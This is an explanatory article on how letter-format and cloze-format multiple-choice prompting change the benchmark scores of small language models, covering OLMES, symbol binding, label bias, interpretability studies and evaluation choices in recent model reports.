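# Letter answers and cloze answers: how question format changes the measured ability of small language models

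## Two ways to put a multiple-choice question to a language model

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Researchers measure what a model has learned with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Many benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, and testers usually put these questions to a model in one of two ways. They can list the possible answers and ask for the letter of the right one, as in a school exam, or they can leave out the list and check which answer's text the model gives the highest probability.

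The two methods can give very different scores, especially for small models. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tried both on Falcon-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, in *OLMES*, a standard for testing language models proposed by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). On a set of grade-school science questions, the model scored 80.6% when they compared the texts of the answers and 25.3%, about the same as random guessing, when they asked for letters.

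### From probabilities to an answer

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token, before any tuning for chat or instructions. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. Given a text q, the model computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The probability of a longer string a, made of tokens a₁, a₂ and so on, follows by multiplication:

P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × P(a₃ | q, a₁, a₂) × …

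A tester could let the model write freely and look for an answer in the output, but Gu and colleagues note that such tasks tend to give less useful signals for small base models and early in training. Multiple choice avoids this problem because the tester only has to compare a few probabilities and check whether the highest-scoring option is correct. It also provides a baseline for interpreting low scores, called the chance level. This is the accuracy of blind guessing, which is 25% with four options and 50% with two.

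A base model has not been trained to follow instructions, so testers usually put some solved examples before the question. All the text the model receives is called the prompt, and a prompt that includes solved examples is a few-shot prompt. OLMES uses five hand-picked examples per benchmark and spreads their correct answers across the letters, because four A's and one B would suggest that A is more likely to be right. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compared test setups on 26 models of two billion parameters, judging each setup by whether its scores rose with training, were clearly above chance and ranked the models consistently. Setups with five examples did better than setups with none in 70% of the paired comparisons.

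### One question, two prompts

Gu and colleagues illustrate the two formats with a question from ARC-Easy, the easier part of a collection of real grade-school science questions.

| | Letter format | Cloze format |
|---|---|---|
| Question in the prompt | Earth's core is primarily composed of which of the following materials? | The same |
| Options in the prompt | A. basalt; B. iron; C. magma; D. quartz | None |
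| End of the prompt | "Answer:" | "Answer:" |
| Continuations to compare | A, B, C, D | basalt, iron, magma, quartz |
| Right continuation | B | iron |

In the letter format, the model's answer is the label s with the highest

P(s | question and listed answers).

In *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), the model's answer is whichever of the four labels has the highest probability. If B has a probability of 3% and the other letters have less, the answer is B, even though most of the probability lies on tokens that are not labels. Spacing also matters, because most tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, treat an "A" at the start of a line and an "A" after a space as different tokens. OLMES therefore puts a space before each label in the list, so that it is the same token as the label after "Answer:".

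In the cloze format, named after fill-in-the-gap exercises, the tester appends each answer to the question separately and computes P(a | q). The model processes "iron" without any sign that "magma" was an alternative. A hybrid format lists the answers without labels and then scores their texts, but Gu and colleagues leave it aside because few standard evaluations use it.

### Scoring the text of an answer

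Letter answers can be compared by their raw probabilities. Answer texts differ in length, and each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so comparing raw probabilities tends to favour short answers. Testers therefore normalise the score. Gu and colleagues distinguish four versions of the score, all based on the natural logarithm of the probability, ln P, which is negative and closer to zero for more likely strings.

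An example with made-up probabilities and token counts shows how they differ. Suppose a question asks which tub massages the bather with jets of water, and its options include "Bathtub" (wrong) and "Whirlpool bath" (right). Counting the leading space, as OLMES prescribes, "Bathtub" has 8 characters and "Whirlpool bath" has 15. The tokenizer splits "Bathtub" into 2 tokens and "Whirlpool bath" into 4.

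| Score | Formula | "Bathtub" | "Whirlpool bath" | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | ln P(a \| q) | −4.0 | −6.0 | "Bathtub" |
| Per token | ln P(a \| q) ÷ tokens | −2.0 | −1.5 | "Whirlpool bath" |
| Per character | ln P(a \| q) ÷ characters | −0.50 | −0.40 | "Whirlpool bath" |
| Against the answer alone | ln P(a \| q) − ln P(a \| "Answer:") | −4 − (−10) = 6 | −6 − (−17) = 11 | "Whirlpool bath" |

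The last score, a form of pointwise mutual information, measures how much the question raises the probability of the answer. "Whirlpool bath" is a rare phrase, so its probability without the question is very low. Here the question makes it about 60,000 times more likely, compared with about 400 times for "Bathtub".

Dividing by tokens makes the result depend on the tokenizer. If another tokenizer cut "Whirlpool bath" into two tokens and the total probability stayed the same, its score would be −3.0 and "Bathtub" would win. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), which describes a widely used testing program from the research group EleutherAI, presents division by bytes as a way to remove this dependence. Gu and colleagues are unconvinced, because the score only has to rank answers within one model, whose tokenizer is fixed. The dependence can still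 matter when comparing models, since two models that assign identical probabilities to whole answers could get different marks.

These choices change scores a great deal. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the cloze accuracy of 15 base models averaged 33.0% with raw scores, 42.5% per character, 44.2% per token and 54.1% with the mutual-information score. On ARC-Easy, the mutual-information score gave the lowest accuracy of the four, 70.0%, compared with 78.7% per character. No version is best on every benchmark, so OLMES specifies one for each, partly on principle. For BoolQ, whose answers are only "yes" and "no", it uses the raw score, because dividing by characters would favour "yes" for its extra letter.

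### What the cloze format cannot do

The pair "bathtub" and "whirlpool bath" comes from *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021), which uses it to make a different point. In the paper's question, a man wants to submerge himself in water, and the options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". "Bathtub" is not an option, but it is a good answer and a more common phrase, so a model gives it much of the probability and leaves little for "Whirlpool bath". A wrong but common word such as "Puddle" can then score higher than "Whirlpool bath". The paper gives a second example with GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 rates "USA" above "Canada", but it rates "Canada" above "U.S. of A."

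This is competition between synonyms, in which wordings of the same answer split the probability and the test counts only the listed one. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) defines its amount as the probability of all wordings of an answer minus that of the listed wording, summed over the answers. According to the same paper, the competition is harmless when unlisted strings have too little probability to change which option ranks first. Suppose one option has a probability of 0.55, the other 0.30, and all unlisted strings together 0.15. Even if the whole 0.15 belonged to synonyms of the second option, its total would be only 0.45, and the first would still rank higher. Cloze scores often don't meet this condition. In the invented table above, the two answers have probabilities of about 1.8% and 0.25%, so the unlisted strings have more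 than enough probability for synonyms to change the result.

The mutual-information score reduces the problem by compensating for rare wordings. It does not help with an option like "none of the above", whose truth depends on the other options. Gu and colleagues point out that the cloze format cannot properly handle such an answer because the prompt does not contain the other options.

Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, add that the cloze format mixes up how likely a string is as an answer with how likely it is as English. A line from *Macbeth* may score badly as the answer to a question about *Macbeth* simply because its wording is unusual. They also note that a cloze question with n options needs n passes through the model, or 2n with the mutual-information score, while the letter format needs only one.

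### What the letter format requires

Listing the answers removes all of these difficulties but adds a new one. The model must arrive at "iron" and then produce "B", the label beside it in the prompt. Robinson and colleagues named this skill of linking a chosen answer to its label and producing that label symbol binding. They take it as a sign of the skill when a model chooses the same answer after the options are reordered. GPT-3 failed on a question with the options "Pizza", "Lollipop" and "French beans". It answered A when A was pizza, and still answered A when the order was reversed and A was French beans.

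To measure the skill, they present a question with its options in every possible order and take the share of orders that yield the most frequent answer. Four options have 24 orders. A model that always chooses the letter A picks each answer in six of them, so it scores 25%. Because the score measures consistency rather than knowledge, a model that always picks the same wrong answer scores 100%. Wiegreffe and colleagues later isolated the skill with another test, the Colors task, in which the prompt already states the answer.

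One way symbol binding can fail is label bias, a model's tendency to prefer one letter whatever the question. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, measured it on 1,000 questions with 250 right answers at each letter. Llama-30B, a model from Meta, answered A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. The bias can raise a score as well as lower it. On the full benchmark, Llama-30B scored 53.1%, which rose to 68.2% when the researchers moved every right answer to A and fell to 41.2% when they moved them all to D. When the right answers are spread evenly, a model that always gives the same letter scores exactly at chance, whatever it has learned about the subject.

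Zheng and colleagues then tested whether models favour certain letters or certain positions in the list. With GPT-3.5-turbo, shuffling the letters so that B could label an option in any position barely changed the imbalance, but removing the letters cut it by about four fifths. This suggests that the imbalance came mainly from the letter tokens, though some other models still had an irregular preference for certain positions.

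*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) separates label bias into how often a model's answer changes when the options are reordered and which letters the changing answers land on. The study tested 41 checkpoints (saved copies of models) on 12 benchmarks, rotating the options of each question so that every answer appeared once at every letter. A model that keeps choosing the same answer uses each letter equally often, so only questions on which its answer changes can produce an imbalance. The share of such questions fell steeply as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95. The letters on which the changing answers landed followed the model's general preference among letter tokens. Label bias therefore does the most harm when a model is unsure, which happens more often with weaker models. *RBCorr* (2026) reports a consistent pattern, in which larger models usually spread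 their answers more evenly over the labels than smaller ones of the same family, and instruction-tuned models more evenly than base models.

### From cloze to letters

The cloze format came into general use with GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper by Tom Brown and colleagues that introduced the model, compared answers by their probability per token on most multiple-choice benchmarks. It used the mutual-information score on ARC, OpenBookQA and RACE, where that score worked better.

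*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, which now has 14,042 four-option test questions in 57 subjects. The prompt gave up to five solved examples and ended in "Answer:", and whichever of the four letters the model gave the highest probability counted as its answer. Three smaller versions of GPT-3, with up to 13 billion parameters, scored between 24.9% and 26.0%. The largest, with 175 billion, scored 43.9%.

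For a time, MMLU was an exception in using letters. When Robinson and colleagues surveyed the field in 2022, developers of nearly every large language model still used cloze for multiple-choice questions. Their comparison shows why cloze made sense for the models of 2020 but was beginning to make less sense for newer ones. On OpenBookQA, GPT-3 scored 57.4% with the best cloze scoring method and 41.4% with letters. Codex, a version of GPT-3 further trained on computer code, scored 65.6% with cloze and 83.0% with letters.

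As models improved, testers switched from cloze to letter answers, often without saying so. The developers of Llama 2 and Falcon reported cloze scores on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC, while the reports on GPT-4 and Llama 3 gave letter scores that were also labeled ARC-Challenge. Gu and colleagues found two published "25-shot ARC-Challenge" results for the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, 60.2% on a public leaderboard that used cloze and 78.6% from Meta, which used letters. The OLMES standard now calls for running both formats and keeping the higher score.

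## Naming the letter is a separate skill, learned later

Cloze accuracy rises earlier in training than letter accuracy. Gu and colleagues measured both on MMLU's validation questions at checkpoints during the training of OLMo-7B-0424, a seven-billion-parameter base model from Ai2. Early on, cloze accuracy was already above chance, while letter accuracy stayed near the chance level of 25%. Letter accuracy began to climb after about 400 billion tokens. It overtook cloze accuracy, which levelled off, and was well ahead by the end of training.

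Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (2024), which also covers the 7B models, gives this run's length as about 2.05 trillion tokens, so letter accuracy began to rise about a fifth of the way through. The timing differs between models. The same card gives an MMLU letter score of 52.0% for OLMo-7B-0424 but only 28.3% for the original OLMo-7B, which has the same number of layers and internal width but finished training barely above chance. Ai2 had changed the training data and schedule between the two.

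The MMLU curve alone cannot show what the model gained at 400 billion tokens, because answering an MMLU question with a letter takes both knowledge of the subject and symbol binding. The cloze scores suggest that the model lacked symbol binding before then, but a direct test needs questions that require no knowledge.

### An early case: Chinchilla

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind built such a test in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023). They first ran three sizes of the company's Chinchilla model on MMLU, scoring the answers once by letter and once by text.

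| Parameters | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by answer text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7B model scored slightly above chance by text and at chance by letter. A six-point gap is weak evidence, so the researchers added synthetic questions. One asks which of four word fragments corresponds to "concent", and one of the fragments is "concent" itself. Only the 70B model did better than guessing.

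The smaller models' average value of −ln P(right letter) equalled ln 4, or about 1.39, the value a model gets by giving each of the four letters a probability of 25%. These models had therefore learned that one of the four letters comes next, but not how to tell which. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the skill appears only in large models because multiple-choice questions are rare in training text, not because the task is hard for a neural network.

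### The Colors task

Ai2 publishes checkpoints of its OLMo models, so Wiegreffe and colleagues could look for the point in training when a single model acquires the skill, which comparing three finished models does not show. Their Colors task consists of questions such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", followed by four labelled colours. The wrong options are chosen at random from the ten colours in the dataset. Three questions serve as solved examples and the other 105 as the test.

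Each test question appears four times, with the right colour at A, B, C and D in turn. The score is the average over the four versions, so label bias alone cannot raise it above chance. The researchers repeated this with the labels Q/Z/R/X and 1/2/3/4, making 12 prompts per question.

A model could also fail the test because it can't find the colour in the prompt. As a control, Wiegreffe and colleagues removed the list of options, asked the same questions, and took the most probable next token as the answer. All their models produced the right colour word every time, so when one of them fails the Colors task, the cause must be the list and its labels.

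Wiegreffe and colleagues then tested checkpoints of OLMo 0724 7B, the base model that Ai2 released in July 2024. After 80,000 training steps (updates of the model's parameters), it was still near chance on the Colors task. After 100,000 steps it was near 100%, although its letter scores on harder benchmarks could still be poor. The last checkpoint is at about 652,000 steps, so the change happened 12% to 15% of the way through training. This is early in the run, as they note, but later than the point at which cloze scores rise above chance.

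The Colors task also helps interpret low scores in finished models. Many models in the study were perfect or nearly perfect on it but far from perfect on MMLU, so their MMLU errors are more likely to come from the difficulty of the questions than from symbol binding.

### Inside the model

Wiegreffe and colleagues also traced how a model chooses its answer letter. They mainly studied OLMo 7B Instruct, a version of the July model tuned to follow instructions, and checked the results on a Llama and a Qwen model.

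These models process text in a stack of layers, 32 in the case of OLMo. At each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the hidden state, and each layer adds to it:

h(layer n) = h(layer n − 1) + attention output + MLP output

Each layer's attention output comes from 32 attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens in the prompt. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on one token's hidden state at a time. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's hidden state by a fixed matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. It then converts the logits into probabilities.

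To find the layers that determine the letter, the researchers used activation patching:

1. They run the model on a question whose right answer is at A, and the model answers A.
2. They run it on the same question with the right answer moved to B, check that the model answers B, and store its hidden states.
3. They run the first prompt again, but at one layer they replace the final token's hidden state with the stored one, and record the scores of all four letters.
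4. They repeat this for every layer.

If the answer changes from A to B, the replaced hidden state must have contained the information that determines the letter. In OLMo 7B Instruct, replacements changed the predicted letter on the Colors task only from layer 24 onward. Layer 24 also had the main effect on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short passage, with small contributions from layers 22 and 23. When the researchers patched parts of layers separately, they traced the effect of layer 24 to a single attention head.

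Their other method, vocabulary projection, shows when the letter can be read from the hidden state. The researchers multiply the hidden state after any layer by the final matrix, as if the model ended there. The right letter's score rose most at layers 26 and 29, and the letter did not stand out immediately after layer 24, so the model seems to need a few more layers to turn the information into a high score for a particular token.

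This also happened mostly in the attention heads. The MLPs raised the scores of all four letters together, while the attention outputs of layers 26, 27 and 29 raised the right letter's score above the others. Only one to four of the 32 heads in a layer had a noticeable effect on any letter's score, and some raised particular letters more than others.

Unusual labels delayed the process. With Q/Z/R/X in the prompt, OLMo first gave some probability to A, B, C and D in its middle layers, although those letters were not in the prompt, and then switched abruptly to the right label at layer 29. The Qwen model made the same switch at layer 23. With the labels 1/2/3/4, the letters A to D never received noticeable probability. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 may encode the position of the right answer in the list and layer 29 the label at that position. This initial shift toward A to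 D might explain why some models do badly with unfamiliar labels.

Vocabulary projection shows only what the final matrix can extract, so a letter that doesn't appear in an early layer's projection may still be encoded there. Patching replaces one hidden state at a time, so it can miss effects that depend on several. The analysis also covers only questions that the model answered correctly, so it provides more evidence about how symbol binding succeeds than about how it fails.

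In projections from checkpoints at 100,000 and 200,000 steps, the base model already ranked the right letter first on the Colors task, but by a small margin. The margin grew with further training until the right letter had nearly all the probability. Accuracy reached its ceiling long before the margin stopped growing, because the scoring rule counts any lead as a full success. On harder benchmarks, the margins were still small at the end of training, even for correct answers.

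Chinchilla seems to work in a similar way. In the 70B model, Lieberum and colleagues found "correct letter" heads that attend from the final token to the label of the right answer and raise that label's score. These heads select the label using information that other heads bring to the final token from the text of the right answer. The selection relies partly on a general feature, an option's place in the list, and partly on the specific letters A to D. Even the 70B model did badly when the researchers used numbers as labels, so a model that succeeds with A, B, C and D may not be able to bind answers to other labels.

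### Choosing an option before naming it

Both studies looked mainly at the final token, where the model is about to produce the letter. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) asked whether the model has chosen an option before that point. They studied two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, on ARC-Easy and on a version of the Colors task that replaces the named object with "this object", so the model cannot use stored facts about corn or bananas.

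Wong and colleagues mainly used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict something from a hidden state. They trained the probes to predict which of the four options was the winner, using hidden states from the end of the option list up to the last token before the answer. In ordinary prompts the second option always has the label B, so a probe that predicts "B" might be detecting either the second position or the letter. To separate the two, they shuffled the labels, so that the second option might now be D, and applied the same probes without retraining them.

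Immediately after the last option, probes in the middle layers still identified the position of the winning option but not its new letter. Close to the answer, probes in the late layers identified the letter but no longer the position. The models appear to select an option as soon as they have processed the list, and to attach the letter only when they are about to answer.

A probe can detect information that the model does not use, so the researchers also patched the part of the hidden state that the probe relies on. They measured how much of the original letter's score this restored:

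faithfulness = (patched − altered) ÷ (original − altered)

The terms are the logits of the original letter in the patched run, in a run on an altered prompt, and in a run on the original prompt. A value of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and a value of 1 means that it fully restored the logit. The value was close to 0 at the end of the option list and rose above 1 at the last token before the answer. So although the probe detects the early choice, changing the part it detects does not change the letter. The model may store the choice in several places, or in a form that a linear probe only partly captures.

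If choosing an option and naming its letter are separate steps, a model could do the first and fail at the second. That would explain how a model can score above chance on cloze questions but at chance on letter questions. However, Wong and colleagues studied only finished models that can already answer by letter. Nobody has yet used these probes to show that a checkpoint from before the jump chooses the right option and then fails to name it.

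### Teaching a small model to answer by letter

If a model has the knowledge and lacks only symbol binding, brief training on letter answers should raise its letter scores on subjects the training did not cover. Bunn, Wiegreffe and Bogin (2025), in *Fine-Tune on the Format First*, tested this on ten checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, from a run of 400,000 steps and one trillion tokens.

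They tuned each checkpoint to produce the right letter, training it for 1,000 steps on 32,000 multiple-choice examples. The examples came from SciQ (science questions with supporting passages), SWAG (questions about everyday situations), or both in equal parts. The table gives the last checkpoint's results in percent. The untuned scores come from prompts without solved examples.

| Test | Chance | Letters, untuned | Answer text, untuned | Letters, tuned on SciQ | Letters, tuned on SWAG | Letters, tuned on both |
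|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colors, 4 options | 25 | 31 | 97 | 100 | 67 | 100 |
| Colors, 10 options | 10 | 9 | 97 | 99 | 15 | 85 |
| ARC-Easy | 25 | 24.7 | 46.1 | 58.3 | 35.3 | 57.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 20.9 | 33.9 | 49.1 | 35.2 | 49.0 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 24.6 | 39.8 | 33.5 | 52.8 | 51.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 25 | 27.5 | 22.5 | 40.7 | 29.6 | 37.6 |
| PIQA | 50 | 51.6 | 73.4 | 52.2 | 57.3 | 62.4 |

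The untuned model almost always gave the right colour by text, but it scored only 31% by letter on the four-option Colors questions. Adding three solved examples to the prompt did not help, and the score was then 22%. The test has only about a hundred questions, so neither score is clearly different from chance. After tuning on both sets, the model answered every four-option Colors question correctly, and its ARC-Easy score more than doubled.

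Some of the gain on ARC-Easy could come from practice with science questions, since SciQ covers similar material. Such practice cannot explain the Colors result, and it is a weak explanation for CommonsenseQA, where tuning on SciQ alone raised the letter score from 20.9% to 49.1%. The model probably had most of what it needed for these questions before the tuning.

The table overstates how well tuning compares with cloze. Bunn and colleagues calculated their cloze scores from raw probabilities, with no solved examples, and the model scored below chance on OpenBookQA. Gu and colleagues used five solved examples and divided each answer's score by its length in characters. They measured a cloze score of 68.3% for OLMo-1B on ARC-Easy, ten points above the best letter score after tuning, though the two papers may not have used the same checkpoint.

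The choice of cloze method may also explain a disagreement about how to track progress during training. On ARC-Easy and Social IQa, a benchmark about social situations, Bunn and colleagues found that only the tuned letter scores rose steadily across the ten checkpoints, while their cloze scores were mostly flat or noisy. Ai2's own developers still rely on cloze at this size. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) used it in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* to compare tokenizers on a one-billion-parameter model because they consider it more informative for small models.

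Tuning can evidently teach a model to answer one benchmark by letter without teaching it symbol binding that works elsewhere. The model tuned only on SWAG reached 81.2% on SWAG but just 67% on the four-option Colors task, and 15% with ten options. When Bunn and colleagues varied the number of SWAG examples from 10 to about 50,000, scores on the other tests kept improving up to the largest set, so the part of the skill that does transfer took more than a handful of examples to learn.

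PIQA, a benchmark about practical physical tasks, is the only test on which every tuned model scored below the untuned model's cloze score. PIQA questions have two options and the tuning questions have four, but this difference cannot fully explain the result, because the model tuned on both sets scored 100% on a two-option version of the Colors task. For PIQA, the cloze format remained the better measure of this model even after it had learned to name letters.

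## How the format changes which model looks better

The two published ARC-Challenge scores for Llama3-8B, 60.2% by cloze and 78.6% by letter, suggest different amounts of progress since Meta's previous models. On the leaderboard that used cloze, the larger Llama2-13B scored 59.4%, so the two models look about equal. In Meta's own letter results, Llama2-13B scored 67.6%, eleven points behind Llama3-8B. Gu and colleagues collected ARC-Challenge scores from six sources and found that even the cloze scores disagreed. Llama2-7B scored 45.9% in Meta's paper, which used no solved examples, and 53.1% on the leaderboard, which used 25.

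To compare the formats under equal conditions, the researchers tested 15 base models from 2023 and 2024, with between one billion and 70 billion parameters, on ten benchmarks. Each model took every benchmark in both formats, and all models received the same five solved examples for a given benchmark. The researchers used all of MMLU and between 500 and 1,267 questions from each of the other benchmarks.

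### Reversals

The table shows four comparisons in which the model that leads by cloze falls behind by letter. Scores are in percent.

| Benchmark | Models | By cloze | By letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Falcon-7B / StableLM2-1.6B | 42.1 / 37.1 | 28.0 / 40.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | Llama2-7B / OLMo-7B-0424 | 54.2 / 51.2 | 52.6 / 66.9 |
| OpenBookQA | Llama2-7B / Llama3-8B | 57.8 / 56.2 | 54.8 / 77.2 |
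| Average of all ten | Llama2-13B / Llama3-8B | 71.4 / 71.0 | 67.8 / 74.7 |

Only the MMLU row shows a true reversal, with one model clearly ahead by cloze and the other clearly ahead by letter. In the other three rows, the cloze leads are small enough to be noise, so it's safer to say that the models look about equal by cloze and far apart by letter. A developer who looked only at cloze scores on OpenBookQA would see no reason to prefer Llama3-8B to Llama2-7B, although Llama3-8B is 22 points ahead by letter.

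StableLM2-1.6B ranks twelfth of the 15 models on MMLU with cloze answers and seventh with letter answers. The models it overtakes, Pythia-6.7B, RPJ-INCITE-7B, OLMo-7B, MPT-7b and Falcon-7B, have at least four times as many parameters, but their letter scores are between 25.4% and 30.0%, close to chance.

Size alone does not determine whether a model can answer by letter. In a table of 40 models, Gu and colleagues list Qwen2-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, at 45.3% on MMLU by letter, higher than Falcon-7B's score in either format. Qwen2-0.5B is newer than Falcon-7B, and changes in training data may explain more of the difference than the number of parameters does.

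Letter scores are of little use for ranking models that can't yet answer by letter. On ARC-Challenge, eight of the 15 models score between 24.1% and 28.1% by letter, a range not much wider than sampling error would produce. The same eight score between 31.4% and 49.7% by cloze.

### Strong models and the limits of cloze

The problem is reversed for strong models, which score lower by cloze. Llama3-70B scores 93.7% on ARC-Challenge by letter but only 69.0% by cloze, so its error rate is nearly five times as high without the options in the prompt. Cloze also shrinks the differences between good models. Llama3-8B scores 12.0 points higher than Llama2-13B on ARC-Challenge by letter, but only 0.9 points higher by cloze.

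HellaSwag and WinoGrande do not follow this pattern. On HellaSwag, Mistral-7B scores 83.0% by cloze and 71.5% by letter, and even Llama3-70B does very slightly better by cloze. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what an ambiguous word refers to, Llama3-70B scores 84.1% by cloze and 79.6% by letter.

This may be because, in the cloze format, HellaSwag and WinoGrande both amount to judging which text is more natural, which is what base models train on. In a HellaSwag question, the model receives only the start of the passage, with no "Question:" or "Answer:" around it. WinoGrande reverses the usual arrangement by keeping the ending fixed and varying the text before it. In one question, John moves a couch from the garage to the backyard to create space, and the model has to decide which of the two is small. The tester gives the model one text that continues "The garage" and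 another that continues "The backyard", and compares the probability of "is small" after each.

Gu and colleagues wondered whether stronger models would eventually score higher with letter answers here too. In their longer table, four of the 40 models already do so on HellaSwag, and one, Qwen2.5-72B, does so on all ten benchmarks, including WinoGrande.

### Keeping the better of two scores

The OLMES standard requires testing each model in both formats and keeping the higher score on each benchmark. Gu and colleagues argue that cloze measures a model's knowledge of a subject before it has learned to answer by letter, while letters give a more realistic and accurate score afterwards. Using only one format would misjudge either the weaker or the stronger models. Taking the higher score lets a tester compare a one-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter model.

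Testing a model in both formats takes little more computation than using cloze alone, but multiplies the computation needed for letters alone, because cloze requires a separate pass through the model for every option. OLMES limits the computation by using five examples, sampling 1,000 questions from most of the large benchmarks, and using the mutual-information score only for three benchmarks where it helps. The researchers estimate that their whole study took about 400 hours on one graphics processor.

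*OPEN-1B* (2026), a report on a one-billion-parameter model, applies the rule in its ten-task average but still gives separate MMLU results by letter only, for efficiency. MMLU takes the most compute of the ten benchmarks to run by cloze. In the letter-only results, OLMo 2 1B, Ai2's model of the same size, scores 26.9% after four trillion tokens of training. That is so close to the 25% expected from guessing that it shows almost nothing about what the model knows.

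A deeper objection is that the rule puts two different measurements into one ranking. On MMLU, it uses Falcon-7B's cloze score of 42.1% and StableLM2-1.6B's letter score of 40.4%. This puts Falcon-7B 1.7 points ahead, although it leads by 5.0 points when both models answer by cloze and trails by 12.4 when both answer by letter. Gu and colleagues see the higher score as the better estimate of how well each model can do the task. That is reasonable to report, but a 1.7-point gap between a cloze score and a letter score is hard to interpret. Readers need to know which format each score came from, and OLMES tables show this by marking letter scores with a dagger.

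The third objection is statistical. Each score contains random error, and picking the higher of two noisy scores tends to pick the one with the luckier error. Suppose that a model's true accuracy is the same in both formats, that each score has a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, and that the two errors have correlation ρ. The higher score then exceeds the true accuracy on average by

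σ × √((1 − ρ) ÷ π).

With 1,000 questions and an accuracy of 75%, σ is about 1.4 percentage points, so the excess is about 0.8 points if the errors are independent. It should be smaller in practice because both formats use the same questions, so their errors are probably correlated. The excess disappears when one format is far ahead, as it usually is for weak models on ARC-Challenge or MMLU. It matters most in close comparisons, such as those between strong models on HellaSwag.

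Gu and colleagues did not measure this effect directly, but they checked how much scores move when a tester changes small details. They used five models and three benchmarks (ARC-Easy, OpenBookQA and PIQA) and tried three variants:

1. They changed the wording and layout, for example by writing "A)" for "A." and "Correct answer:" for "Answer:".
2. They replaced three of the five solved examples.
3. They made both changes together.

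The average over the original and the three variants was usually within one point of the original score. The largest difference was 1.4 points, for Pythia-1B on OpenBookQA. The variants did not change which format scored higher in any of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. However, each result is the better of two scores, so this check cannot detect an upward bias that they all share. Gu and colleagues expect larger differences with less natural prompts, such as ones that use rare symbols as labels.

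The OLMES paper considers a further safeguard, rotating the options so that each answer appears at every letter, but concludes that the gain is not worth the computation. The right answers in its benchmarks are spread fairly evenly over the letters, so a model with a strong label bias gets a letter score near chance, and OLMES then uses the model's cloze score.

### What developers do now

Ai2's own reports show how much the rule can matter. Walsh and colleagues evaluated OLMo 2 and its competitors with the OLMES suite, but apparently did not apply the rule to MMLU. Their main table gives the original OLMo-7B's cloze score on ARC-Challenge (46.4%) but its letter score on MMLU (28.3%), although the model gets 40.5% on MMLU with cloze answers. By Gu and colleagues' numbers, OLMo-7B-0424 beats OLMo-7B on MMLU by 1.9 points with cloze answers, 26.1 points with letter answers and 13.9 points under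 the rule.

With its next generation, Ai2 moved away from accuracy for small models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes two sets of tests. Developers use the "Base Easy" suite to choose training data in small experiments, and the "Base Main" suite to follow the full training run and to choose data for its later stages. On multiple-choice questions, Base Easy ignores the wrong options and measures only the probability of the right answer:

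bits per byte = −log₂ P(right answer | question) ÷ length of the answer in bytes

Lower values are better. If a model gives an eight-byte answer a probability of 1/16, the value is 4 bits ÷ 8 bytes = 0.5. If further training doubles the probability to 1/8, the value falls to 0.375, even if a wrong option still ranks first and accuracy has not changed. Ai2 found useful differences on this suite in models of only 190 million parameters. A small model that beat another on Base Easy also tended to beat it on Base Main.

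*Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) makes the same choice. It compares models of up to one billion parameters and includes a multiple-choice test in its main table only if at least one model of that size scores five points above chance. Every model is at chance on letter-format MMLU, so the table uses bits per byte for MMLU instead. The table leaves out BoolQ, where always giving the more common answer scores 62%. Several models scored below that, and changing only the random seed for training moved results by ten points.

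Bits per byte can also be misleading, because a model can improve its score by becoming more fluent in scientific English, which makes wrong answers more likely as well as right ones. A competition at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, produced some evidence that this happens.

The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which develops the Falcon models, organised a competition to find tests that work early in training, and described the results in *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC* (2026). Participants received checkpoints of six models, two designs each at 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters, and had to propose tests of scientific knowledge that would give clear results within the first 200 billion training tokens. Scores on letter-format MMLU mostly hovered around 25% in this period, while the same models' scores on the organisers' baseline, a cloze version of MMLU, rose steadily.

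The organisers combined three measures into a score for each proposed test:

score = 0.5 × signal quality + 0.1 × ranking consistency + 0.4 × scientific compliance

Signal quality is high if results rise smoothly from checkpoint to checkpoint. Ranking consistency is the share of later checkpoints at which the design that led before 200 billion tokens is still ahead. Scientific compliance is how far a model trained on scientific text outscores one trained on general web pages. HellaSwag did well on the first two measures but scored zero on the third because the two models performed similarly on it.

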